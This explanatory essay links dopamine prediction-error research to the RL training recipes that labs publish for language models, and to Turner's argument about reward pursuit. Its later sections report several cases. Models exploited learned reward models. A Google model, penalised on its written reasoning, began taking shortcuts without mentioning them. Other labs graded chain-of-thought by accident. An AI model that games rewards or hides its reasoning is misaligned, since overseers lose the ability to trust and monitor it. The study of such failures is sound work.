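*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared TD errors with the activity of single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey learned to touch a lever when a small light came on, and received a drop of juice for doing so.

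| Situation | Dopamine neurons at the light | Dopamine neurons at the usual time of the juice |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | No burst | Burst |
| After learning, juice arrives | Burst | No change |
| After learning, no juice | Burst | Drop below the normal rate |

The pattern matches the TD error in all three rows. The middle row is the clearest evidence against a pure reward signal, because the monkey drinks the juice but the neurons don't respond to it. When the researchers later added an earlier cue that told the monkey which of two levers to use, the burst moved to that cue.

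Between 55% and 80% of the neurons responded in these ways. They responded similarly to apple and juice, but did not produce the same bursts after a puff of air to the hand or a drop of salt water. They also responded to new stimuli that caught the monkey's attention, usually for only a few presentations. This response doesn't follow from the basic TD model, which assigns no value to novelty.

The comparison needs two assumptions. A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, so Schultz and colleagues took its activity to be the TD error plus a background rate. The drop in firing comes when juice is due, so the brain must track the time since the light. Their model has a separate weight for each moment after the cue, but they acknowledge that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents such intervals.

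Nasser and colleagues describe a later blocking experiment in which Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys. The monkeys first learned that cue A predicted juice. They then received juice after A appeared with a new cue, X, and after two other new cues, B and Y, appeared together. X and Y preceded the same reward, but the reward was unexpected only after Y. When each cue was presented alone, Y produced a burst of dopamine activity and X did not, and the monkeys responded more to Y.

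*Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that when no juice came after X alone, dopamine activity did not fall at the usual time of the reward. When juice did come, the neurons responded with a burst. Although juice had followed X throughout training, it was unexpected without A.

The review also describes a cue signalling that an otherwise expected reward will not come. After this cue, the neurons' activity did not drop when the reward was left out, but they fired a strong burst when one was given. In both experiments, the neurons' response depended on what the monkey had learned to expect as well as on what it received.

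### Changing the signal while the reward stays the same

Optogenetics provides a more direct test of whether dopamine causes learning, which recordings can't show. Researchers make selected neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then activate or silence those neurons with laser light through an optical fibre.

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, added an artificial prediction error to a blocking experiment. Rats first learned that a sound predicted sugar water at a port. The researchers then added a visual cue to the sound and kept the reward the same. In the experimental group, a laser activated dopamine neurons for one second at each delivery of sugar water.

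One control group received the same laser light, but its neurons lacked the light-sensitive protein. The other had the protein but received the laser pulses between trials, to control for any general effect of activating dopamine neurons, such as making the rats more energetic.

When the visual cue first appeared alone, the experimental rats spent more time in the port than either control group. The stimulation had restored learning that the fully predicted reward alone would not have produced. Over all three test trials, however, the difference between groups was only a trend (p = 0.055). In a separate demonstration of ordinary blocking, without stimulation, the groups differed clearly over three trials but not on the first. The direction of the result supports the prediction-error account, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

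The stimulation might also have made the sugar water more rewarding. Behaviour during learning can't easily rule this out, because adding 1 to the reward has the same effect on the multiplier as adding 1 to the error:

(R + 1) − V = (R − V) + 1

To test whether dopamine stimulation changes a reward's value, Steinberg and colleagues offered rats two flavours that they liked equally and activated dopamine neurons while the rats drank one of them. The rats' preference didn't change, which is evidence against a change in the reward's value. The result also fits the temporal-difference error account slightly poorly, because the flavour was a cue for the stimulation and, on that account, might have gained value from it.

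In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the sugar water with plain water. Control rats soon spent less time in the port after the sound, but rats that received dopamine stimulation with the water largely behaved as before. The next day, without stimulation, these rats no longer spent more time in the port than the controls, but they still entered it sooner, so at least part of the effect outlasted the stimulation.

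Silencing dopamine neurons can have the opposite effect. Nasser and colleagues describe a variation on over-expectation in which two cues that each predicted one pellet appeared together, and two pellets followed. The reward matched the prediction, so the cues should have kept their strength. But when the researchers briefly silenced dopamine neurons at the time of the reward, the rats later responded less to both cues, as they would have if the reward had been smaller than expected.

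One worry is that the artificial bursts are unnaturally long. Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons for one second in the blocking experiment and three seconds in the water experiment, whereas the natural response to a reward lasts about 200 milliseconds, according to *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*. That paper's experiment copied the natural response more closely, and this was still enough to reinforce an action.

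*Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes similar results in monkeys. One visual cue preceded juice, and another preceded juice plus dopamine stimulation. Dopamine neurons came to respond more strongly to the second cue, and the monkeys developed a preference for it over 20 to 25 repetitions.

### What the burst at a cue does

After learning, dopamine neurons respond to the cue instead of the reward. This burst could be a TD error that trains the animal about whatever came before the cue. It could also be the prediction itself, which another part of the brain stores and later subtracts from the reward. Recordings can hardly separate these possibilities. If the value before the cue is zero, no reward arrives with it and there is no discounting, the TD error at the cue is

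0 + V(cue) − 0 = V(cue)

so the error and the prediction are the same number.

Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*, tested whether the dopamine burst at a cue carries a prediction of reward or only a prediction error. They silenced dopamine neurons when the cue began, first in a blocking experiment. If the burst carries the prediction, silencing it should make the reward surprising again, and the rats should learn about the added cue. The added cue instead stayed blocked, as expected if the burst is only an error and the prediction survives without it.

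The other experiment used second-order conditioning, as in Pavlov's demonstration with the metronome and the black square. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* reports that rats first learned that a tone predicted food, and were then presented with a light followed by the tone. The researchers silenced dopamine neurons during the change from light to tone. The light later produced less food-seeking than it would have without the silencing, as expected if the dopamine burst at the tone drives learning about the light.

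The blocking result alone would be weak evidence, because an ineffective laser would also leave blocking intact. The second result makes that explanation unlikely, since silencing the same kind of burst changed learning. But neither experiment shows what the rats learned about the light. It could have gained value of its own, or the rats could have learned that it leads to the tone.

### A circuit that computes a temporal difference

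If dopamine neurons signal TD errors, something must calculate the difference between successive value estimates. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for that calculation in mice. They replaced natural reward with stimulation of dopamine fibres in the lateral nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, a large region that receives many dopamine connections. They adjusted the stimulation for each mouse to match its dopamine response to a drop of water.

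One odour preceded stimulation on 75% of trials, and another never did. Over many days, the five stimulated mice developed dopamine responses to the first odour, and their dopamine activity dropped when the expected stimulation didn't come. The response to the stimulation also became smaller when the odour predicted it. Three control mice without the light-sensitive protein showed none of these changes.

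The learned responses were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water, perhaps because the stimulation affected a small area on one side of the brain, or because natural rewards supply something the stimulation lacks. An earlier report had not found these changes, but *Stimulation of VTA dopamine inputs to LH upregulates orexin neuronal activity* also describes a gradual rise in dopamine release at a cue that precedes stimulation.

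Campbell and colleagues then looked at the neurons that receive the dopamine. After training, neurons in the nucleus accumbens with D1 dopamine receptors responded more to the odour that predicted stimulation, but did not respond to the dopamine release itself. Their activity therefore resembled a learned value rather than a reward.

To see how this value-like signal affects dopamine neurons, the researchers stimulated D1 neurons in untrained mice with seven patterns of light pulses. The dopamine neurons responded mainly to changes in the stimulation. Their activity rose when it started and fell when it stopped, and slow upward ramps produced different responses from slow downward ones.

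During steady stimulation, dopamine activity settled slightly below its normal level. This is a detail that a pure difference would not predict but TD learning does. If the value stays at 1 and the discount is 0.9 per step, then

γV(S′) − V(S) = 0.9 − 1 = −0.1

Researchers used a small feature of the dopamine signal to estimate the discount from the neurons themselves. They obtained about 0.53 per second, close to one earlier estimate of 0.56 and well below another of about 0.9.

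They also tested the circuit with natural rewards. Mice learned that an odour predicted water, and the researchers then temporarily silenced the lateral nucleus accumbens with a drug. Dopamine neurons responded less to the odour and much more to the predicted water, while their response to unpredicted water barely changed. Removing V from R − V should have this effect, because V reduces the error only when the water is predicted.

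These experiments identify a source for the value terms in the TD error, but not for the reward term, which the artificial task replaced with laser light. They show what the circuit can do in isolation, and Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that other circuits may change or add to its role in natural behaviour.

### Cues that gain associations but no value

In basic TD learning, an error changes the value of a cue. An animal could instead learn which event follows which, and use that to predict when food will come. Researchers call the first kind of learning *model-free* and the second *model-based*. Both can lead a rat to the food port, so researchers can't tell from port visits alone which kind it used.

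Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) used another measure, *conditioned reinforcement*, in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*. They gave rats a lever that only turned on a cue. Rats will press for a cue that has gained value, and they normally keep pressing even when they no longer want the particular food the cue predicted.

In their first experiment, rats learned that one neutral cue, A, led to another, X. The researchers then added a third cue, C, alongside A. Because A already predicted X, rats would not normally learn that C also led to X. In eight rats, the researchers used laser light to activate dopamine neurons for one second at the start of X. Eight control rats received the light but lacked the light-sensitive protein needed for it to activate the neurons. Both groups later learned that X predicted food.

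When C appeared alone, the stimulated rats went to the food port more than they did for a comparison cue, but the control rats did not. Dopamine had therefore restored learning of the link from C to X. However, the stimulated rats pressed the lever no more for C than for the comparison cue, although they did press it for X, which had come directly before food.

The rats had only eight stimulated trials in that experiment, so C might have gained too little value to measure. The second experiment had 14 rats in each group and tested the two theories against each other. If two neutral cues A and B occur together a few times, and B later predicts food, rats also look for food after A. After many pairings of A and B, they do this less, possibly because they come to treat "B after A" as different from B alone.

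If dopamine strengthens the link between cues, stimulation should act like extra pairings and reduce food-seeking after A. If dopamine adds value to A, food-seeking should increase. The stimulated rats lost the usual preference for A over a comparison cue, as the association account predicts, and pressed no more for A than the controls did.

In the third experiment, with six rats per group, one sound led to food only after a visual cue, X, and another sound only without it. Rats learned these combinations faster when they received dopamine stimulation at the sounds that followed X. After 280 stimulated trials, these rats still pressed for X no more than the controls did.

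These lever results rest on finding no difference in small groups. Even X in the first experiment, which had predicted food directly, increased pressing only modestly, so the test could have missed a small gain in value. The second experiment is less open to this objection because stimulation changed food-seeking in the opposite direction to what added value would predict. However, this argument depends on the explanation of why extra pairings reduce responding.

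The same rats did press a lever to activate their dopamine neurons directly, so the stimulation worked. Sharpe and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a cue became reinforcing after many direct pairings with dopamine stimulation and no other obvious event. They see no contradiction, because they think what an animal learns from a dopamine signal depends on how long the signal lasts and what else is happening.

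Several of these researchers also worked on the experiments by Maes and colleagues. The findings are compatible if dopamine is an error signal that changes more than one kind of memory. In the general update α × m × d, dopamine could still supply the multiplier m, while the parameters that d selects would include links between events as well as values.

The dopamine signal might not be a prediction error about reward alone. Dudhabhate and Costa describe experiments in which dopamine neurons responded when one reward replaced another of similar size but a different kind. In other experiments, making a particular reward less attractive immediately reduced the dopamine response to it, before the animal could learn new values through repeated errors.

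In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors in a common framework*, Sadacca and colleagues (2016) found that dopamine neurons responded similarly to cues whose value rats had learned directly and cues whose value they could only infer. The TD formula doesn't specify how V is calculated, so an inferred value can enter the error just as a learned one can. This result is therefore easier to fit into the original theory than a dopamine response to a change in flavour without any change in value, which requires a larger revision.

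### Looking backwards from a reward

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) rejects the TD account. It proposes that animals learn by looking backwards from a reward to find its probable causes. On this view, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, and the animal later turns its backward associations into predictions.

For example, suppose that a bell precedes nine out of ten food deliveries but occurs before only one in ten randomly chosen moments. The difference, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, makes the bell a likely cause of food. To predict food after a bell, the animal also has to take into account how common bells and food are. If food comes in 5% of intervals and bells in 10%, Bayes' rule gives

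P(food after bell) = 0.9 × 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.45

Backward and forward associations can therefore differ greatly. A bell can precede nearly every meal and still usually lead to nothing.

An unexpected reward has no known cause, so this theory also predicts a strong dopamine response to it and a weaker one once the animal learns what causes it. The standard recordings therefore fit both theories. Jeong and colleagues report eight tests whose results matched their own model but not the basic TD account.

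Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) replied in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They trained mice to expect a reward after a cue and then gave extra rewards at other times. Anticipatory licking and the dopamine response to the original cue both decreased when the extra rewards came without warning, but neither changed when another cue signalled them.

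A simple measure of contingency can't explain this. If reward follows the cue 90% of the time and comes in 10% of other intervals, the contingency is 0.8. If reward comes in 40% of other intervals instead, the contingency falls to 0.5, whether or not another cue announces the extra rewards. Qian and colleagues found that their results also conflicted with Jeong and colleagues' causal model.

In a TD model, extra rewards that arrive unannounced raise the value of waiting between trials, so the original cue increases value by less. If another cue announces the extra rewards, the model's response to the original cue can stay nearly unchanged, provided the model represents the time between trials suitably.

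This defence of the TD error depends on finding a suitable representation of the animal's situation. *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, by Starkweather and Uchida, reviews evidence that dopamine neurons use probabilities over possible situations when the animal is uncertain which one it is in. Such a representation is plausible, and the TD error has to use some representation. But if researchers can choose a new one after each failed prediction, the theory is difficult to refute.

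The same problem arises with dopamine levels that rise steadily as an animal approaches a fully predicted reward. Dudhabhate and Costa note that basic TD learning does not predict these ramps, but a curved relation between distance and value does. The evidence would be stronger if researchers measured the curve independently and then predicted the ramp from it.

*Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance* raises a different objection, that dopamine controls how animals move and does not encode reward prediction errors. Movement often changes as an animal learns, so signals for movement and prediction error are easy to confuse. Campbell and colleagues have evidence that movement does not fully explain the dopamine response. When they silenced the nucleus accumbens, mouth movements increased after both predicted and unpredicted water, but the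 dopamine response rose sharply only for the predicted water.

### Errors about actions

Movement-related dopamine activity can also be a learning signal. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in the tail (the rear part) of the striatum in mice that chose between two actions according to a sound. They found signals that matched an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action an animal takes and the action expected in that situation.

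Suppose the prediction for turning left after a high sound has a strength of 0.3. If the mouse turns left, the action prediction error is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the association between the high sound and turning left becomes stronger. Once the strength reaches 0.9, the same action gives an error of only 0.1. The calculation does not include reward, so a mistaken turn would strengthen its association as much as a correct one.

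An action prediction error in the tail of the striatum can build a habit but doesn't indicate which habits are useful. Greenstreet and colleagues' models and experiments suggest that reward prediction errors elsewhere in the striatum first guide the mouse towards rewarded actions, and action prediction errors then stabilise the repeated associations. Reward isn't part of the error that scales learning in the tail, but it still affects what is learned there by influencing which actions the mouse repeats.

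This result counts against the claim that all dopamine signals are reward prediction errors, but it is compatible with many dopamine neurons in other pathways carrying them. Dudhabhate and Costa consider the evidence for these errors strongest in dopamine neurons that connect to the lower part of the striatum, especially the nucleus accumbens. Campbell and colleagues found a TD-like calculation in two further parts of the striatum, but they did not test the tail of the striatum.

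### Whether the brain contains a reward signal

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain parts of their own brains. Later work linked the most effective sites to dopamine pathways, and before the recordings from monkeys, many researchers believed that dopamine was the brain's reward signal. Sutton and Barto point out that the 1954 experiment is mainly about reinforcement. A TD error would also make the rats press more, so the lever pressing isn't evidence that dopamine carries R.

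They also describe experiments on fruit flies in which activating certain dopamine neurons instead taught the flies to avoid something, as an electric shock would. Dopamine's effect on learning depends on which neurons release it and which receive it, so it has no fixed meaning as reward or error.

The TD account still has to explain where R comes from. Schultz and colleagues wrote that any brain circuit that calculates the error needs access to a measure of reward value, and they assumed that this information reaches the dopamine neurons. The dopamine response to an unexpected reward may be the closest we have to a direct measurement of R, because V is then close to zero and the error is close to R. But that response comes after the calculation, so it doesn't show that a separate reward signal exists before the calculation.

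When Campbell and colleagues silenced the nucleus accumbens with a drug, they removed much of the prediction, but dopamine neurons still responded strongly to water. Information about the water must therefore reach these neurons by a route that doesn't depend on the nucleus accumbens, though it could arrive through one pathway or many.

The learning rule is the same whether a dopamine neuron receives the total reward from another neuron or adds up the components itself. Suppose that sweetness contributes 0.5 to the response, relief from thirst 0.3 and fullness 0.2. If all three signals reach the dopamine neuron separately, their total is still 1, and the neuron can subtract a prediction from it even if no earlier neuron represented that total.

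R depends on the animal as well as on the water or food. Schultz and colleagues note that the reward value of a stimulus changes with an animal's internal state and past experience. A drop of water, for example, is worth more to a thirsty monkey than to one that has just drunk. The brain must therefore combine information about the drop with information about the body to compute anything like R.

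Sutton and Barto consider it unlikely that an animal's brain has a "unitary master reward signal". They treat the reward term, R, as a useful abstraction that summarises the combined effect of neural signals from many systems that assess sensations and states. It need not correspond to any single neuron or pathway.

The reward term, R, is harder to test than the TD error. The TD error predicts particular bursts and pauses in dopamine firing, which experimenters can look for or create artificially. But if R is only a summary, failing to find a neuron that carries it would not count against the theory.

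An animal may not have a single total reward. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, describes dopamine neurons as sending a global reward signal to the striatum and frontal cortex, but also reports prediction errors in some striatal neurons. Dudhabhate and Costa describe newer models in which different dopamine neurons have their own value functions. Sutton and Barto allow for separate prediction errors in different parts of the brain, which could help assign credit when a decision has several components. If those errors are also computed from different mixtures of bodily and sensory signals, the single R in the textbook equation would correspond to several quantities in the animal.

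## What published training recipes feed into the update

Several developers of language models publish the formulas behind their training updates. None of the recipes below uses the reward itself as the multiplier, and the developers disagree about what to use instead.

### Two reference points

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People ranked answers, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. OpenAI then trained the language model with PPO, using a critic as the baseline and subtracting a KL penalty from the reward at every token. The penalty was meant to limit over-optimisation, in which a model finds answers that score well with the reward model but not with people.

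The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO three years later. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) begins with R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Its reward added a score for a correct result to a score for using the required format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because models had learned to exploit them in long training runs, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation.

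R1-Zero's KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001. In the earlier example with a coefficient of 0.1, an answer with a log ratio of 12 lost 1.2 points of reward. At 0.001 it would lose 0.012. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run, so the penalty measured only the model's drift since the last replacement.

For R1, DeepSeek added the share of words in the target language to the reward, because R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese. The change slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people find the results more readable. When all 16 answers to a question are correct and well formatted, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in that share, as it does with rewards for brevity.

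A second stage of 1,700 steps added reward models for general requests. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had judged, so the information about helpfulness came directly from another language model.

### The recipes side by side

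DeepSeek changed its method in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and again in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Moonshot, another Chinese company, trained *Kimi K2* (2025) with reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments, and extended this to text and images together in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The table also draws on *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Alibaba's Qwen team), *MiniMax-M1*, *Magistral* (Mistral) and *Olmo 3* (Allen Institute for AI), all from 2025. A dash means the description of the update has no such step.

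| Model | Raw reward | Penalties | Baseline | Normalisation | Clipping | Discarded samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Reward model fitted to human rankings | KL, in the reward | Critic | – | Ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Correctness, format, language; reward models for general requests | KL, in the loss | Group mean | Group standard deviation | Ratio above 11 | – |
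| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Correctness, language; rubric scores for general requests | Length; KL, in the loss | Group mean | – | Yes, limits not stated | Some below-average answers |
| Kimi K2 | Correctness; the model's own rubric judgements | Length; drift from the model that wrote the answers | Group mean | – | – | – |
| Qwen3 | Checker's score | Left out of the formula | Group mean | Group standard deviation | Ratio for the whole answer | – |
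| MiniMax-M1 | Checkers and reward models | Length | Group mean | Group standard deviation | Caps the ratio, keeps the gradient | Groups with equal rewards |
| Magistral | Correctness, format, language | Length | Group mean | Standard deviation of the minibatch | Upper limit raised | Groups with equal rewards |
| Olmo 3 | Checkers and a language-model judge | – | Group mean | – | Upper limit raised | Groups with equal rewards |
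| DeepSeek-V4, final stage | None | Divergence from teacher models | – | – | – | – |

Every recipe after InstructGPT that uses a reward compares several answers to the same prompt, and most rely on automatic checks when the task allows them.

A recipe records what a developer used, which is weak evidence about what made the model good. R1-Zero was trained with a KL penalty and division by the standard deviation, and its score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Olmo 3 was trained without either and also improved, but it started from a different model and used different data. R1-Zero's performance also jumped at step 8,200 of training, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, a change the table doesn't include.

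### Reasons for dropping the critic

DeepSeek omits the critic mainly to save computing resources. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a critic is typically as large as the model it evaluates. Lambert likewise points out that PPO needs a policy, a reward model, a reference model and a critic, so removing the critic saves memory and reduces the number of processors required.

Moonshot gave a different reason for training without a critic in *Kimi k1.5* (2025). A model learns something useful when it makes a mistake and then recovers, but an accurate critic would give the mistake a negative advantage. Scoring only the final result would reinforce the whole attempt, including the mistake.

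I don't think this argument works for the average update. Suppose the model solves a problem 60% of the time, but only 40% of the time after a certain wrong turn. A perfect critic gives that turn a multiplier of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Without a critic, and with the average success rate as the baseline, the turn gets +0.4 in the 40% of cases where the model recovers and −0.6 in the other 60%, which also averages −0.2. Individual recoveries are still reinforced, which may matter when the model sees few samples, but saving memory is the stronger reason.

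### Dividing by the standard deviation

In V3 and R1, DeepSeek calculated the advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from each reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* leaves out the division, and its description of the formula gives no reason for the change. Following Dr. GRPO, the Allen Institute's researchers also leave out the division to avoid giving extra weight to very easy and very hard questions.

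Mistral divides by the standard deviation of a whole minibatch, so every group in it has the same divisor and the division doesn't favour questions of any particular difficulty. Mistral's researchers also tried dividing within groups and not dividing at all, and found no significant difference, much as Andrychowicz and colleagues had found for simulated robots.

An answer's length can also change the multiplier. V3.2 keeps GRPO's original averaging, which divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. If half the answers in a group are correct, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5. Each token then gets −0.0005 if the answer has 1,000 tokens but only −0.00005 if it has 10,000, so longer wrong answers are penalised less per token. V3.2's separate length penalty presumably offsets some of this. DAPO and several later recipes average over all the tokens together, which gives each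 token the same weight regardless of answer length.

### Keeping, correcting or removing the KL penalty

InstructGPT's reason for a KL penalty is weaker when a checking program replaces the reward model, because a correct result is harder to fake than a high score from a neural network. Mistral removed the penalty because the model moved far from the reference anyway and keeping a copy of the reference model wasn't worth the computation. The Allen Institute reports that removing it allowed freer updates without destabilising training.

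DeepSeek found that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. For V3.2 it also corrected the penalty's gradient, which addresses the problem that Tang and Munos identified in the usual estimate.

As before, u is π_ref/π for a token, and ρ is the ratio that PPO clips. The old and new penalties are

old: β(u − 1 − log u)

new: βρ(u − 1 − log u)

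The extra factor looks minor, but ρ also depends on the parameters, so it changes the gradient. Differentiating shows what each penalty adds to the number that multiplies ∇ log π:

old: β(u − 1)

new: βρ log u

Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 10% and the current model gives it 0.01%, so u is 1,000. With β = 0.001 and ρ = 1, the old penalty adds 0.999 to the token's multiplier, about as much as a typical GRPO advantage, while the new one adds 0.007. DeepSeek reports that the old penalty's very large weights on unlikely tokens made the updates noisy and training unstable. The new term equals −βρ log(π/π_ref), so the penalty is still in the loss but has the same effect as subtracting β times the log ratio from each token's reward.

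### Clipping and discarding

PPO programs commonly clip the ratio ρ at 0.8 and 1.2. *DeepSeek-R1* sets ε to 10, which puts the limits at −9 and 11. A ratio of probabilities can't be negative, so only the upper limit applies. A token that starts at 2% can rise to 22% before clipping stops it, compared with 2.4% under the common setting. DeepSeek says that a low limit removes the gradients of many tokens and harms performance, while a high one can make training unstable.

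MiniMax similarly complained that words such as "wait" and "however", which often begin a correction, were rare in its starting model and tended to exceed the limit after a single update. *APPO* (2026) explains that MiniMax's method, CISPO, clips the weight on a token instead of removing the token's update. If a token's ratio is 2.5, the limit is 1.2 and the advantage is positive, PPO's rule gives the token a multiplier of zero, while CISPO gives it 1.2 times the advantage. The Qwen team instead clips whole answers, arguing that ratios for single tokens are too noisy and that a score for a whole answer calls for a ratio computed over the whole answer.

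V3.2 adds a rule that ignores an answer if its advantage is negative and the current model is much less likely to write it than the model that produced it. DeepSeek argues that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and that mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it. The rule made training more stable in some cases. It also means that the advantages used in the update may no longer add up to zero, as they do when the baseline is subtracted and every answer is kept. In a group with four correct and four wrong answers, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. If the rule removes two of the wrong answers, the remaining advantages add up to +1.

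DeepSeek generates answers with one program and trains with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This mismatch accounts for part of the apparent change in the model. Because the rule uses the generating program's probabilities, a large enough mismatch can remove an answer from training even if the parameters haven't changed.

Interruptions to hardware can also affect which answers enter the training data. At DeepSeek, other jobs may interrupt the machines that generate this data. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that restarting interrupted answers from scratch would favour short ones, because they are more likely to finish before the next interruption. If interruptions arrive at a constant rate and half of all 10,000-token answers finish without one, only a quarter of 20,000-token answers do. The model would then learn to write shorter answers even without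 a length penalty in the reward. DeepSeek avoids this by saving every token and resuming where the answer stopped.

### A final stage without reward

DeepSeek finished training V3.2 with a single reinforcement learning stage that combined reasoning, tool use and general requests. For V4, it used GRPO only to train specialist models, with different length penalties for brief and extended reasoning. It then used *on-policy distillation* to train the final model to imitate more than ten of these specialists. In this method, the final model writes an answer, and the training program compares the final model's probabilities with those of the specialist for that subject.

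In the simplest version, the multiplier for each token is

log(π_teacher / π_student)

If the student gives a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 40%, the multiplier is +0.69. If the probabilities are swapped, the multiplier is −0.69, even if the answer is correct. If the probabilities are equal, it is zero.

DeepSeek found this version too noisy because it uses only the token that the student wrote. V4 instead compares the probabilities of every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000. Each possible token then has its own multiplier at each position, weighted by the student's probability for it. DeepSeek says this method avoids the performance loss that often follows merging models' weights or mixing many tasks in one reinforcement learning stage.

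The final update trains the student to match the teachers and contains no reward, so reward isn't the multiplier at that stage. Much of the information still came from rewards, which influenced the student through the teachers' earlier training. That influence isn't visible in the last stage's code alone.

In V4, the model in training also scores its own answers on tasks without an automatic check, using written criteria. Reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that this gives robust scores and needs few human annotations. But it departs from Sutton and Barto's principle that a learner shouldn't be able to change its own reward at will. Because the same parameters produce both the answers and the scores, an update could in principle raise the scores by making the judge more lenient. Training the model to judge well is supposed to prevent that.

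### What closed laboratories disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish long safety documents about their leading models, but nothing comparable to DeepSeek's formulas and settings. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages, and about one covers model training. Outsiders cannot fill in a row of the table for these companies' current models. Some of the most specific public information about their rewards comes from accounts of mistakes.

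*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes one such mistake at Google. A penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to its written reasoning, the text a model produces before its answer. The model then openly discussed fewer shortcuts but more often took them without mentioning them.

This can happen, for example, if the baseline is a plain group mean, though Google hasn't said what it uses. Suppose two of four answers succeed through the same shortcut and earn a reward of 1, while the other two fail and earn 0. One of the successful answers mentions the shortcut in its reasoning and loses 0.5. The group mean is then 0.375, so the answer that mentions the shortcut gets an advantage of +0.125 and the other successful answer gets +0.625. Both updates reinforce the shortcut, but the multiplier is five times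 as large for the answer that doesn't mention it.

Google designed a training signal to discourage shortcuts, but it partly penalised the model for writing about them. Anyone who checked only the written reasoning would have thought the model had improved. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes while reasoning.

Other laboratories have made related errors. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* (chain of thought, another name for written reasoning) reports that this happened in about 8% of training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and that it was at least the company's second independent incident. At OpenAI, some of the language models that graded answers could see the reasoning of the models in training. OpenAI's analysis offers evidence that the reasoning remained useful for monitoring, and Redwood Research's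 *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with that analysis. So access to the reasoning doesn't always do as much damage as in Google's case, and the effect probably depends on what the grader rewards or penalises.

DeepSeek deliberately included R1's reasoning in some of its rewards. The safety reward covered both the reasoning and the answer, and the language reward was computed from the reasoning. The helpfulness reward covered only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. But GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a high-scoring summary also reinforces the reasoning that came before it, even though the reward model was not given that reasoning.

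## Whether trained models come to pursue what was rewarded

When GRPO reinforces a high-scoring response, it reinforces the reasoning along with the answer. If one model reasons about the problem and another reasons about what the grader would accept, their responses get the same multiplier when both score 1 in groups with the same average and spread. So the update rule alone doesn't determine which kind of reasoner training produces.

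### Turner's argument

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that agents trained by policy-gradient methods would mostly not come to pursue reward. Turner's test is whether an agent would choose to get the reward without completing the task or complete the task without getting the reward. An agent that reliably chooses the reward counts as a reward optimiser, even if it has no explicit concept of reward.

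Turner's argument starts from how an update works. In one example, someone goes out for pizza with friends, notices that the shop is close, orders, pays and takes a bite. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts about friends, the shop and pizza that led to the bite. A thought such as "this will activate my reward circuitry" is strengthened only if the person was thinking it at the time. Turner accepts that people who do think this way would gradually come to care more about reward itself.

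Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, which strengthens the robot's habits of recognising and grabbing trash. Later the robot becomes capable enough to work out what the button does. Pressing it would turn the robot into a button-presser that no longer collects trash, and its training so far has given it no motive to become one. Turner expects most learned goals to work this way, because an agent that cares about something can foresee that chasing its own reward signal would replace that concern.

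Turner thinks convergence proofs, such as the one for Q-learning, don't show whether a real agent would ever discover the button. The proofs guarantee that a learner will find the best policy for whatever the reward is, but only if it keeps trying every action, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

Turner expects reward to become a secondary value in some agents, and grants that some people care about it strongly. The argument also depended on where training starts. One objection is that an early robot might think "putting trash away leads to reward", and training might strengthen that thought. Turner replied in 2022 that the robot might just as well think "putting trash away leads to a blue wall".

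By 2025 Turner had conceded that this reply overlooked pretraining. A language model learns from text about graders, tests and reinforcement learning before it receives any reward. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur early, and training may well strengthen them. Turner now regards the question as empirical.

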